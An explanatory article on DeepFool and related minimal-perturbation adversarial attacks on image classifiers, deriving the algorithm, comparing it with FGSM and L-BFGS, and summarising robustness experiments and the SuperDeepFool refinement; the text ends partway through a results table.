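# DeepFool and minimal-perturbation attacks on one or several image classifiers

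## What is a minimal-perturbation attack?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "whale" or "turtle". A minimal-perturbation attack searches for the smallest change to a given picture that changes the label. Researchers use these attacks mainly to measure how fragile a classifier is. If a tiny change is enough, the classifier is fragile at that picture, and averaging the size of the change over many pictures gives a figure for the classifier as a whole. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is one of the best-known attacks of this kind.

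A picture altered in this way, so slightly that a person would still give it the old label, is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found such pictures for every network and image they tried. They reduced a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits to zero with changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random noise about sixteen times stronger, people could hardly read the digits, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Small changes that fool a network are rare, so an attacker has to search for them.

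### Scores, gradients and the decision boundary

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values. A small color photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Call the list $x$. The classifier is a function $f$ that turns $x$ into one raw score, or logit, for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score:

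$$k(x) = \arg\max_j f_j(x)$$

Each score depends on the pixels, so it has a gradient with respect to the input image. The gradient has one entry for each pixel, giving the rate at which the score rises as that pixel brightens. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient in one backward pass through the network. Training adjusts the network's weights, but an attack leaves them fixed and adjusts the image instead.

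The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. A toy classifier with two pixels and two classes, A and B, makes it easy to draw. Let the score of A minus the score of B be

$$g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2$$

The label is A wherever $g$ is positive, and the boundary is the straight line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 2$. The all-white image $x = (1, 1)$ has $g = 5$, so its label is A. In a deep network the boundary is a curved surface in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nobody has a usable formula for it.

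### Four measures of size

The perturbation is the vector $r$ that the attacker adds to $x$. To define the smallest perturbation, one must choose a norm, a rule that gives $r$ a size. Four are in common use, although L0 is strictly a count and is called a norm only by convention.

| Norm | Rule | Size of r = (0.3, −0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 |
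| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| L0 | number of changed pixels | 2 |

The choice of norm matters more than this small example suggests. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01 each gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.28, and so does changing a single pixel by 0.28. But the single-pixel change is 28 times larger in L-infinity and 28 times smaller in L1. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks, that minimizing L0 produces sparse perturbations, and that minimizing L1, L2 and L-infinity produces progressively denser ones.

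None of the four norms captures what people notice or what a real attacker can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, but still defend using the norms. They argue that a classifier that cannot resist small L2 changes will almost certainly fail in realistic conditions too, although resisting them doesn't guarantee that it will hold up there.

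### The minimum-norm problem

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier at the point $x$ as

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x + r) \neq k(x)$$

This quantity is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. To see why, suppose that $x + r$ has a new label, and walk in a straight line from $x$ to $x + r$. The scores vary continuously along the way, so before another class can take the lead it must tie with the old one. The tie lies on the boundary, and it is no farther from $x$ than $x + r$ is. Hence no successful perturbation is shorter than the distance to the nearest boundary point. Conversely, an attacker who has reached that point needs only the slightest further push to change the label. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that the attacker can approach as closely as desired.)

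The minimal perturbation for the toy classifier can be computed exactly. Under L2, the shortest path from (1, 1) to the line is perpendicular to it and has length $5/\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 1$. The perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), which leads to the boundary point (0.4, 0.2). Under L-infinity, the smallest perturbation darkens both pixels by 5/7, or about 0.71. Under L1, it changes only the second pixel, which has the larger weight. But that pixel would have to darken by 1.25, leaving a brightness of −0.25, which no image can have. Most formulations therefore require every pixel of $x + r$ to stay between 0 and 1. With that condition, the smallest L1 perturbation darkens the second pixel by 1 and the first by 1/3, for a total change of about 1.33.

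Definitions also differ on which label the perturbed image must avoid. Many require a label other than the true one, while DeepFool's requires a label other than the classifier's original prediction. The two are equivalent for images the classifier labels correctly. If it already mislabels an image, the minimal perturbation is zero under the first definition.

### Fixed-budget attacks

The main alternative is to choose the size in advance. A fixed-budget attack takes a limit $\varepsilon$ and looks for the worst error within it:

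$$\max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x + r), y)$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from that label. Evaluators usually report robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack with budget $\varepsilon$. According to Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, evaluators conventionally set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 in L2 or 8/255 in L-infinity for CIFAR-10, and to 3.0 in L2 or 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet's larger photographs.

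Cinà and colleagues describe a trade-off between lowering the classifier's confidence in the right answer and keeping the perturbation small. Lowering confidence as far as possible favors large perturbations, so a fixed-budget attack tends to use its whole budget. Keeping the perturbation small leaves the image just across the boundary, where the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the right one.

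Minimum-norm attacks give more information per image than fixed-budget attacks. Suppose that five correctly classified images lie at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 from the boundary. Robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at a budget of 1.0, and it can be calculated for any other budget without running a new attack. Plotting robust accuracy against perturbation size gives the robustness curve. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, consider this curve a more complete evaluation than a fixed-budget test, which gives only one point on it. To summarize robustness in a single number, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each perturbation's L2 size by the L2 size of its image and average the results over a test set.

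### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Deep networks have no closed formula for the minimal perturbation like the one for the toy classifier, so practical attacks search for it step by step. Each attack returns one perturbation $r$, and running the classifier on $x + r$ shows whether it changes the predicted class. If it does, $\|r\|$ is an upper bound on the true minimum distance. The true minimum can easily be smaller, because the search may have reached one part of the boundary and missed a nearer one. A robustness curve built from these distances therefore lies on or above the true curve.

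A weak attack can only make a classifier look more robust than it is. If one attack finds a perturbation of size 0.9 for an image and another finds one of size 0.6, then 0.6 replaces 0.9 as the estimate of the smallest perturbation. The worst overestimates come from gradient masking, where a defense distorts the network's gradients so that they no longer lead to the boundary. Attacks that follow the gradients then fail, although the boundary may be as close as before. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defenses to be incorrect, and they blamed much of this on the difficulty of testing.

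A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below some size changes the label. Methods for such proofs exist, but Carlini and colleagues noted that the computation was often infeasible even for modest-sized networks. The proofs also covered only the specific images examined.

### White-box access

DeepFool is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the model fully. It needs the network's scores and their gradients, which an outsider usually cannot obtain. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls black-box attacks the most practical kind in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In its examples of real incidents, people trying to get past a commercial detector of phishing pages simply cropped, masked or blurred images, without optimization.

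One reason to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Secrecy is also weak protection here, because an attacker can train a substitute model and craft adversarial examples against it, which often fool the real target too. Another reason is that full knowledge can help testers find rare failures, even when they expect no attacker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas a deliberate search with full knowledge might find it.

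Assuming a white-box attacker also makes logical sense, because if no perturbation below a given size exists, no attacker can find one, whatever they know. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) places white-box measurements between robustness in the true worst case, which they overstate, and robustness against less informed attackers, which they should understate. The latter holds only if the white-box attack is competent. When a method without gradients beats one that uses them, gradient masking is the likely explanation, and the white-box figure is unreliable.

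### Attacks before DeepFool

Szegedy and colleagues had already posed the minimum-norm problem in 2013, in a targeted form: find the smallest $r$ for which the classifier gives a chosen wrong label $l$, with all pixels between 0 and 1. They judged the exact problem hard and replaced the strict demand on the label with a penalty:

$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x + r,\, l)$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the optimizer penalizes the size of the perturbation. If $c$ is too high, the optimizer prefers a tiny perturbation that doesn't change the label; if it is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. So they solved the problem repeatedly with a general-purpose optimizer called L-BFGS, using a different $c$ each time. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) later described this as a search for the value of $c$ that yields an adversarial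 example of minimum distance. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, meaning it had a single valley, but the losses of neural networks are not convex, so the method only approximates the minimum. It was also slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it on a laptop at more than 4 seconds per image on a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, went to the other extreme. Their fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, uses one gradient and takes one step:

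$$r = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss that training minimizes. The formula comes from replacing $J$ near $x$ with a linear function that has the same value and gradient at $x$. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, this linearized loss rises most when every pixel changes by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. With $n$ pixels and gradient entries of average magnitude $m$, the total rise is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples this way, arguing that in high dimensions many negligible changes add up to a large one.

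For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the step is the most damaging one possible within the budget $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of distinguishing 3s and 7s. A nonlinear network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits perturbed with the same budget.

FGSM is a fixed-budget attack, so it is poorly suited to measuring the distance to the decision boundary. It changes every pixel by the same amount whether the boundary is near or far. To get a distance from it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had to pick the smallest $\varepsilon$ that fooled the network on 90% of the images, because on some datasets no $\varepsilon$, however large, fooled it on all of them. But FGSM took only 20 milliseconds on the MNIST network, compared with over 4 seconds for the older method. DeepFool was an attempt to combine that sort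 of speed with a search for the nearest boundary, by linearizing the classifier again at each of a few steps.

### One perturbation, several models

A minimal-perturbation attack can also target several separate classifiers with one perturbed image. The attacker knows every model fully and sets a requirement for each model's label. For example, one model might have to give a particular wrong label while another keeps the right one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2020) write the models' labels as a list $K(x) = (k_1(x), \dots, k_m(x))$ and look for the smallest $r$ in L2 for which $K(x + r)$ matches a list the attacker wants. This differs from attacking an ensemble that merges its members' outputs into one answer, where misleading a majority may suffice. It is also harder than attacking one model, since a perturbation that fools one classifier may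 do nothing to another (*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, 2019). If every model must misclassify the image, the perturbation has to be at least as long as the largest of the models' individual minimum distances. For some requirements, a suitable perturbation may not exist, as Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity warn in *Attacking Model Sets with Adversarial Examples* (2020). Yet in their ImageNet experiments, one visually insignificant perturbation made six networks label a photograph of a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, as a bison, balloon, pole, acorn, washbasin and custard apple, respectively.

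## How does DeepFool reach the decision boundary?

DeepFool uses the exact formula for the minimal perturbation of a linear classifier. A deep network isn't linear, but it behaves roughly like a linear classifier close to any given image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore approximate the network near the image with a linear classifier, use the formula to move the image, and repeat from the new position until the label changes.

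### Two classes and a flat boundary

With two classes, A and B, one function is enough: as before, let $g(x)$ be A's score minus B's. Suppose first that $g$ is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

$$g(x) = w^\top x + b$$

The boundary $g(x) = 0$ is then a flat hyperplane, and the weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to it. A perturbation $r$ reaches the boundary when $w^\top r = -g(x)$. Any part of $r$ that runs parallel to the boundary leaves $g$ unchanged and only adds length, so the shortest $r$ lies along $w$. Solving for its length gives

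$$r = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

This perturbation moves $x$ to its orthogonal projection on the boundary, and its length is $|g(x)| / \|w\|_2$. For the toy classifier $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2$ at the white image (1, 1), the perturbation is $-\tfrac{5}{25}(3, 4) = (-0.6, -0.8)$, the same as before.

The length depends on how far ahead A's score is and how steeply that lead changes with the pixels. A large lead can disappear within a short distance if the slope is steep enough.

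### Curved boundaries

In a deep network the slope varies from one image to the next, so there is no single $w$. DeepFool uses the gradient at the current point $x_i$ instead. Near that point,

$$g(x_i + r) \approx g(x_i) + \nabla g(x_i)^\top r$$

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the affine problem again, with $\nabla g(x_i)$ in place of $w$. The step is

$$r_i = -\frac{g(x_i)}{\|\nabla g(x_i)\|_2^2}\, \nabla g(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i$$

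If $x_{i+1}$ still has the old label, the attack computes a new gradient there and takes another step. The perturbation it returns is the sum of all the steps.

Suppose a toy classifier uses $g(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 0.25$, so that its boundary is an arc of radius 0.5 around the black image (0, 0). The image starts at (1, 0), where $g = 0.75$ and the gradient is (2, 0). The first step moves $x_1$ from 1 to 0.625, the second to 0.5125 and the third to about 0.5002. The image gets very close to the arc but never crosses it, because $g$ curves upward and its linear approximation always reaches zero slightly before $g$ does.

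For this reason Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta = 0.02$ in their experiments. After three steps the toy perturbation has length 0.4998. Multiplying by 1.02 lengthens it to 0.5098, which puts the image at $x_1 = 0.4902$, inside class B. A program also needs a way to end the loop in such a case, such as checking the label at $x + 1.02\,r$ after each step. CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, instead checks the label without the factor, adds 0.00001 to every score gap to keep the steps from shrinking to zero, and stops after 50 rounds. It applies the factor of 1.02 at the end. In his doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (2019), Moosavi Dezfooli avoids the problem in theory by counting a point exactly on the boundary as a change of label.

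The approximation can also make a step too long. From (0.25, 0), inside the arc, the first step has length 0.375 and carries the image well past the boundary, although 0.25 would have been enough. The loop stops because the label has changed, and the algorithm does not shorten the step afterwards.

### Many classes

Let $c$ be the original label. Every other class $j$ now has its own score gap,

$$g_j(x) = f_j(x) - f_c(x)$$

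All the gaps are negative as long as $c$ is in the lead, and the attacker succeeds by raising any one of them to zero. (The sign convention is the reverse of the one used for two classes: there the attacker lowered A's lead, and here the attacker raises a rival.)

If the scores are affine, each equation $g_j(x) = 0$ describes a hyperplane. Together these hyperplanes enclose the region where $c$ wins, which is a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces. The image sits inside the polyhedron, and the minimal perturbation is the shortest way out. The attacker computes the distance to every hyperplane and picks the nearest,

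$$l = \arg\min_{j \neq c} \frac{|g_j(x)|}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_2}$$

and then projects onto it:

$$r = \frac{|g_l(x)|}{\|\nabla g_l(x)\|_2^2}\, \nabla g_l(x)$$

This is exact for affine scores. If the path to hyperplane $l$ crossed another hyperplane first, that hyperplane would be nearer, and the attacker would have picked it instead.

Take an image with two pixels, $a$ and $b$, at (0, 0), and let class 1 be its current label. Suppose the gaps to the other two classes are

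$$g_2 = 3a + 4b - 5, \qquad g_3 = a - 2$$

Class 2 trails by 5 points and class 3 by 2. The gradient of $g_2$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and the gradient of $g_3$ is (1, 0), with length 1. The distance to class 2 is therefore 5/5 = 1, and the distance to class 3 is 2/1 = 2. DeepFool moves toward class 2 because it is closer, with the step $\tfrac{5}{25}(3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8)$. An attack that targeted the class with the second-highest score would move toward class 3 and have to go twice as far.

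In a deep network, the faces of the region are curved. DeepFool linearizes all the gaps at the current point $x_i$, which gives an approximating polyhedron

$$\tilde P_i = \{\,x : g_j(x_i) + \nabla g_j(x_i)^\top (x - x_i) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } j \neq c\,\}$$

and moves to its nearest face. It then builds a new polyhedron around the new point, and the nearest face may belong to a different class this time.

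The full multiclass algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with the final factor included, runs as follows:

1. Record the original label $c = k(x)$. Set $x_0 = x$ and $i = 0$.
2. While $k(x_i) = c$, carry out lines 3 to 6.
3. For every class $j \neq c$, compute the gap $g_j(x_i) = f_j(x_i) - f_c(x_i)$ and its gradient $\nabla f_j(x_i) - \nabla f_c(x_i)$.
4. Find the class $l$ with the smallest ratio $|g_j(x_i)| / \|\nabla g_j(x_i)\|_2$.
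5. Compute the step $r_i = |g_l(x_i)| \, \nabla g_l(x_i) / \|\nabla g_l(x_i)\|_2^2$.
6. Set $x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i$ and increase $i$ by 1.
7. Return $1.02 \times \sum_i r_i$.

The loop ends when the label changes, even if the new label is not the class $l$ that the last step moved toward. The procedure is also greedy, because each step is the shortest one from the current image $x_i$, not from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the sum of these steps may not be the minimal perturbation.

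Versions of DeepFool differ in small ways that can affect measurements. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes a variant that stops once the predicted label differs from the true label, rather than from the original prediction. The published algorithm also does not keep pixels between 0 and 1. CleverHans clips them to the permitted range after every step, which can leave the image short of the linearized boundary and make further steps necessary.

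### Other norms

Only lines 4 and 5 depend on the choice of the L2 norm. To adapt them to another Lp norm, one needs to know how much a perturbation of a given size can change a linear function. Hölder's inequality gives the answer:

$$|\nabla g^\top r| \le \|\nabla g\|_q \, \|r\|_p, \qquad q = \frac{p}{p-1}$$

The norm with exponent $q$ is the dual of the norm with exponent $p$. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. To close a gap of $|g_j|$, a perturbation must therefore have an Lp size of at least $|g_j| / \|\nabla g_j\|_q$, and this ratio replaces the one in line 4. The step that attains the bound is

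$$r_i = \frac{|g_l|}{\|\nabla g_l\|_q^q}\; |\nabla g_l|^{q-1} \odot \text{sign}(\nabla g_l)$$

where the power applies to each entry separately and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With $p = 2$ this reduces to the projection above. With $p = \infty$, $q$ is 1, and the formula simplifies to

$$r_i = \frac{|g_l|}{\|\nabla g_l\|_1}\, \text{sign}(\nabla g_l)$$

Every pixel with a nonzero gradient entry changes by the same amount, which DeepFool calculates from the score gap. FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, produces perturbations of the same form, but it uses the gradient of the training loss, and the attacker chooses the amount in advance.

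For L1, the general expression breaks down because $q$ is infinite, but its limit is easy to describe: the whole change goes into the pixel with the largest gradient entry. The two-pixel example gives these distances:

| At x = (0, 0) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | −5 | −2 |
| Gradient of the gap | (3, 4) | (1, 0) |
| L2 distance | 5/5 = 1 | 2/1 = 2 |
| L-infinity distance | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 2/1 = 2 |
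| L1 distance | 5/4 = 1.25 | 2/1 = 2 |

Class 2 is nearest in all three norms, but the step is (0.6, 0.8) for L2, (5/7, 5/7) for L-infinity and (0, 1.25) for L1. The norm can also change which class is nearest. If $g_3$ were $a - 0.9$, class 3 would be at distance 0.9 in every norm, which is nearer than class 2 in L2 and L1 but farther in L-infinity.

The thesis adds a variant for attackers who can change the image only in certain ways. Moosavi Dezfooli describes the permitted changes as a subspace, meaning all combinations of chosen patterns, and projects the gradients onto it before lines 4 and 5. If the attacker in the example can alter only pixel $a$, the projected gradients are (3, 0) and (1, 0). Class 2 is then 5/3 away and class 3 is still 2 away, so the step is (5/3, 0). In a demonstration on a photograph, the permitted patterns were the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various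 sizes and positions. Overlapping copies of these words, too faint for a viewer to see, changed the network's label from a flower to a pineapple.

### Newton's method with more unknowns than equations

Newton's method finds a zero of a function by following the tangent to where it reaches zero, then repeating from there. With one unknown, the tangent reaches zero at a single point. For an image, the equation $g(x) = 0$ is underdetermined because it has hundreds or thousands of unknowns, one for each pixel value, so the linear approximation is zero on an entire hyperplane. Newton's method then needs a rule for choosing a point on the hyperplane, and the obvious choice is the one nearest to the current point.

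With that rule, the method is called normal flow, since each step runs perpendicular ("normal") to the hyperplane. *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010) describes it as a classical algorithm that finds the shortest solution of the linearized equations, adds it to the current point, and repeats until the steps become negligible. Two-class DeepFool is the same iteration, except that it stops when the label changes.

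The connection to Newton's method explains why DeepFool needs so few steps. Close to a solution, Newton's method roughly squares the remaining error at each step. In the circular arc example, $g$ falls from 0.75 to 0.14, then 0.013, then 0.00015. On real networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations.

The theory of Newton's method also shows what DeepFool can't guarantee. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, analyze smooth equations whose gradient never falls below some size $\mu$ and changes at a rate of at most $L$. Their convergence guarantee for full Newton steps covers only starting points where the gap is at most $2\mu^2/L$. Shorter steps at the beginning extend the guarantee to more distant starting points, but DeepFool always takes full steps. Even when the method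 converges, they can't guarantee that it reaches the solution closest to the start, which is the one a minimum-norm attack is meant to find.

Another complication is that many networks contain units with a kink in their response, where the gradient jumps instead of changing smoothly. Pinta (2025), in *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations*, proves a convergence result that allows for some kinks. If the iteration starts close enough to the set of solutions, each step multiplies the distance to that set by a factor that shrinks toward zero. The theorem has several conditions, one of which rules out arbitrarily flat gradients. It concerns equations in general, so one would have to check the conditions for a particular network before applying it to DeepFool.

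Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that two-class DeepFool can be viewed as gradient descent on the score difference, with a step size that adjusts automatically. They also note that the multiclass version resembles sequential convex programming, a family of methods that replace difficult constraints with linear ones at every step.

### The cost of many classes

Line 3 takes the most computation because each class needs its own gradient, and each gradient takes a backward pass through the network. Each step takes ten backward passes for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and would take 1,000 for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes. The whole FGSM attack takes one backward pass.

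Programmers usually avoid this by considering only the classes with the highest scores. Foolbox, another open-source library of attacks, uses ten candidates by default. According to its documentation, a small number is usually sufficient and much faster. CleverHans also computes gradients for only the top ten logits. One of the ten belongs to the original label, which leaves nine other classes. On ImageNet, this reduces the work per step by a factor of 100.

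The shortcut assumes that the nearest class is among those with the highest scores. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who considered only the runner-up, class 3, would move the image to (2, 0). The label would change, but the perturbation would be twice as long as necessary. This error is less likely with nine rival classes than with one, but it can still happen, and it always makes the classifier look more robust.

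### Why DeepFool uses logits

Most classifiers convert their logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. This preserves the order of the classes, so the decision boundary doesn't change. But DeepFool works less well on probabilities than on logits, because softmax adds curvature to the function that DeepFool approximates as linear.

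The toy classifier $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2$ shows how much this matters. At (1, 1) the logit difference is 5, and DeepFool finds the exact answer, a step of length 1. The corresponding probabilities are about 99.3% for A and 0.7% for B, a difference of 0.987. When a network is this confident, moving the image slightly hardly changes the probabilities, so the gradient of their difference has a length of only 0.066. Dividing 0.987 by 0.066 gives a step of about 15, although the boundary is still at distance 1.

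The problem gets worse as the classifier's confidence rises, until the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, the gradient vanishes, and the step involves a division by zero. Logits avoid this, and both libraries use them by default. Logarithms of the probabilities would also work, at least if the program computes them carefully, because softmax divides the exponentiated logits of all classes by the same total. That total cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from another, leaving the difference between the logits.

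### Aiming for a particular label

DeepFool accepts any new label. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) point out in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that an attacker cannot use the published algorithm to obtain a label chosen in advance. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a small modification that allows this, which is to move toward the target class instead of the nearest one at every iteration. This removes line 4, and each step needs only two gradients, however many classes there are. The paper's experiments allowed at most 30 iterations.

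The targeted problem is harder than this small change suggests. An image loses its old label by crossing any one face of the polyhedron, but to acquire label $t$ it has to reach a region where $t$ scores higher than every other class. Suppose the attacker in the two-pixel example wants class 3. Projecting onto $a = 2$ moves the image to (2, 0), where class 3 ties with class 1. But $g_2 = 3 \cdot 2 - 5 = 1$ there, so class 2 is ahead of both. If the attack keeps comparing class 3 with the original class, the gap is zero, so the next step has length zero and the attack stalls with the wrong label.

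The nearest point where class 3 ties with both other classes is (2, −0.25), about 2.02 from the start. Finding it requires satisfying two conditions at once, which a projection onto a single face can't do.

### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first reported their experiments in 2015 and presented the work at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2016. They attacked six networks, two for each of three datasets. For MNIST they trained a small convolutional network of the LeNet type and a fully connected network. For CIFAR-10 they trained a larger LeNet and a Network in Network (NIN) model. For ImageNet they used two networks that others had already trained, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

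Their measure of robustness was the average relative size of the perturbations over the test set (the validation set for ImageNet):

$$\hat\rho_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

Here $D$ is the set of images and $\hat r(x)$ is the perturbation the attack found. A lower average means smaller perturbations. The DeepFool paper also reports this average for FGSM and for the older L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues. The times are for one image.

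| Network | Test error | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (> 4 s) |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (> 2 s) |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (> 50 s) |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (> 7 s) |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
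| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

The ImageNet times come from a GPU and the others from a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration, so the ImageNet times are not comparable with the others.

DeepFool's main advantage over the L-BFGS method was speed. It took less than a thirtieth of the time, and its perturbations were between 4% and 23% smaller. Its speed made it practical to measure robustness on ImageNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described L-BFGS as too slow for large datasets and gave no ImageNet figures for it.

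FGSM's perturbations were roughly 3.5 to 5 times larger than DeepFool's on the small datasets, 13 times larger on CaffeNet and 25 times larger on GoogLeNet. On the MNIST LeNet, the average FGSM perturbation was as large as the image. DeepFool took 4 to 10 times as long as FGSM, but no more than about a second per image.

Part of this gap is due to how the comparison was set up. FGSM is designed for the L-infinity norm, so measuring it in L2 puts it at a disadvantage. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the test on the four smaller networks with the L-infinity version of DeepFool, FGSM's perturbations were only about 2 to 3 times larger than DeepFool's. On NIN, for example, the averages were 0.024 for FGSM and 0.008 for DeepFool, relative to the largest pixel value. FGSM also used a single budget for all images, so most of them received a larger perturbation than they needed. Searching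 for the smallest successful budget for each image would have been fairer and narrowed the gap further.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that their ImageNet figures were the first of their kind, and that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image was enough to fool such networks. The average perturbations in their table are larger, at about 1/370 of the image's size for CaffeNet and 1/530 for GoogLeNet.

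## How close does DeepFool come to the smallest perturbation?

On many modern networks, DeepFool's perturbations are two to four times as long as they need to be. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) traces this to two separate errors and proposes a correction that takes less than twice as much computation in most of the paper's tests. Moosavi-Dezfooli also co-developed the original algorithm.

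### Two conditions for a minimum

If $r$ is the smallest perturbation that changes the label of an image $x_0$, then $x_0 + r$ lies on the decision boundary, because the attacker could shorten any perturbation that went past it.

The smallest perturbation is also perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it arrives. If it arrived at a slant, the attacker could slide the endpoint a little way along the boundary and bring it closer to $x_0$. The gradient of the score gap is itself perpendicular to the boundary, so this second condition means that $r$ is parallel to the gradient at $x_0 + r$. (It assumes a smooth boundary and an L2 minimum that doesn't run into the limits on pixel values.)

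DeepFool checks neither condition. It stops at the first point with a new label, which may lie well past the boundary. The direction of its perturbation comes from gradients at the points it visits along the way, which can differ from the gradient at the boundary.

Both errors show up in a toy classifier with two pixels, $a$ and $b$:

$$f(a, b) = b + a^2 - 1$$

The image keeps its old label as long as $f$ is negative, so the boundary is the parabola $b = 1 - a^2$. At the image (0.5, 0), $f$ is −0.75 and the gradient is (1, 1). DeepFool's first step is $\tfrac{0.75}{2}(1, 1) = (0.375, 0.375)$, which has length 0.530. At the new point (0.875, 0.375), $f$ is 0.14, so the label has changed and the attack stops. But the nearest boundary point is about (0.885, 0.217), at a distance of 0.442 from the image. DeepFool's perturbation is 20% longer than the smallest one, before the final scaling by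 1.02.

Most of this excess comes from overshooting the boundary. A line search, which moves the image back along the same line until it reaches the boundary, shortens the perturbation to 0.457. The remaining 3% comes from the perturbation's direction being wrong. It points along (1, 1), but the direction perpendicular to the parabola where they meet is (1.65, 1), about 14 degrees away.

### Tests on real networks

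To test for overshoot, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues multiplied DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The classifier was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections. If a perturbation ends exactly on the boundary, any $\gamma$ below 1 should restore the original label. But the share of images that fooled the network stayed high until $\gamma$ had fallen to about 0.9. DeepFool had typically gone about 10% too far, and the deliberate factor of 1.02 can explain only about 2 percentage points of that. The official code may overshoot slightly more because, according to *Improved DeepFool* (Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues, 2025), it adds 0.0001 to the score gap for numerical stability, which can make a step too long.

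The direction test uses the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. The cosine is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The table gives the results for three CIFAR-10 networks, with the corresponding angles in brackets. WRN-28-10 is a wider network of the same family as ResNet-18.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.89 (27°) | 0.92 (23°) |
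| ResNet-18 | 0.14 (82°) | 0.72 (44°) |
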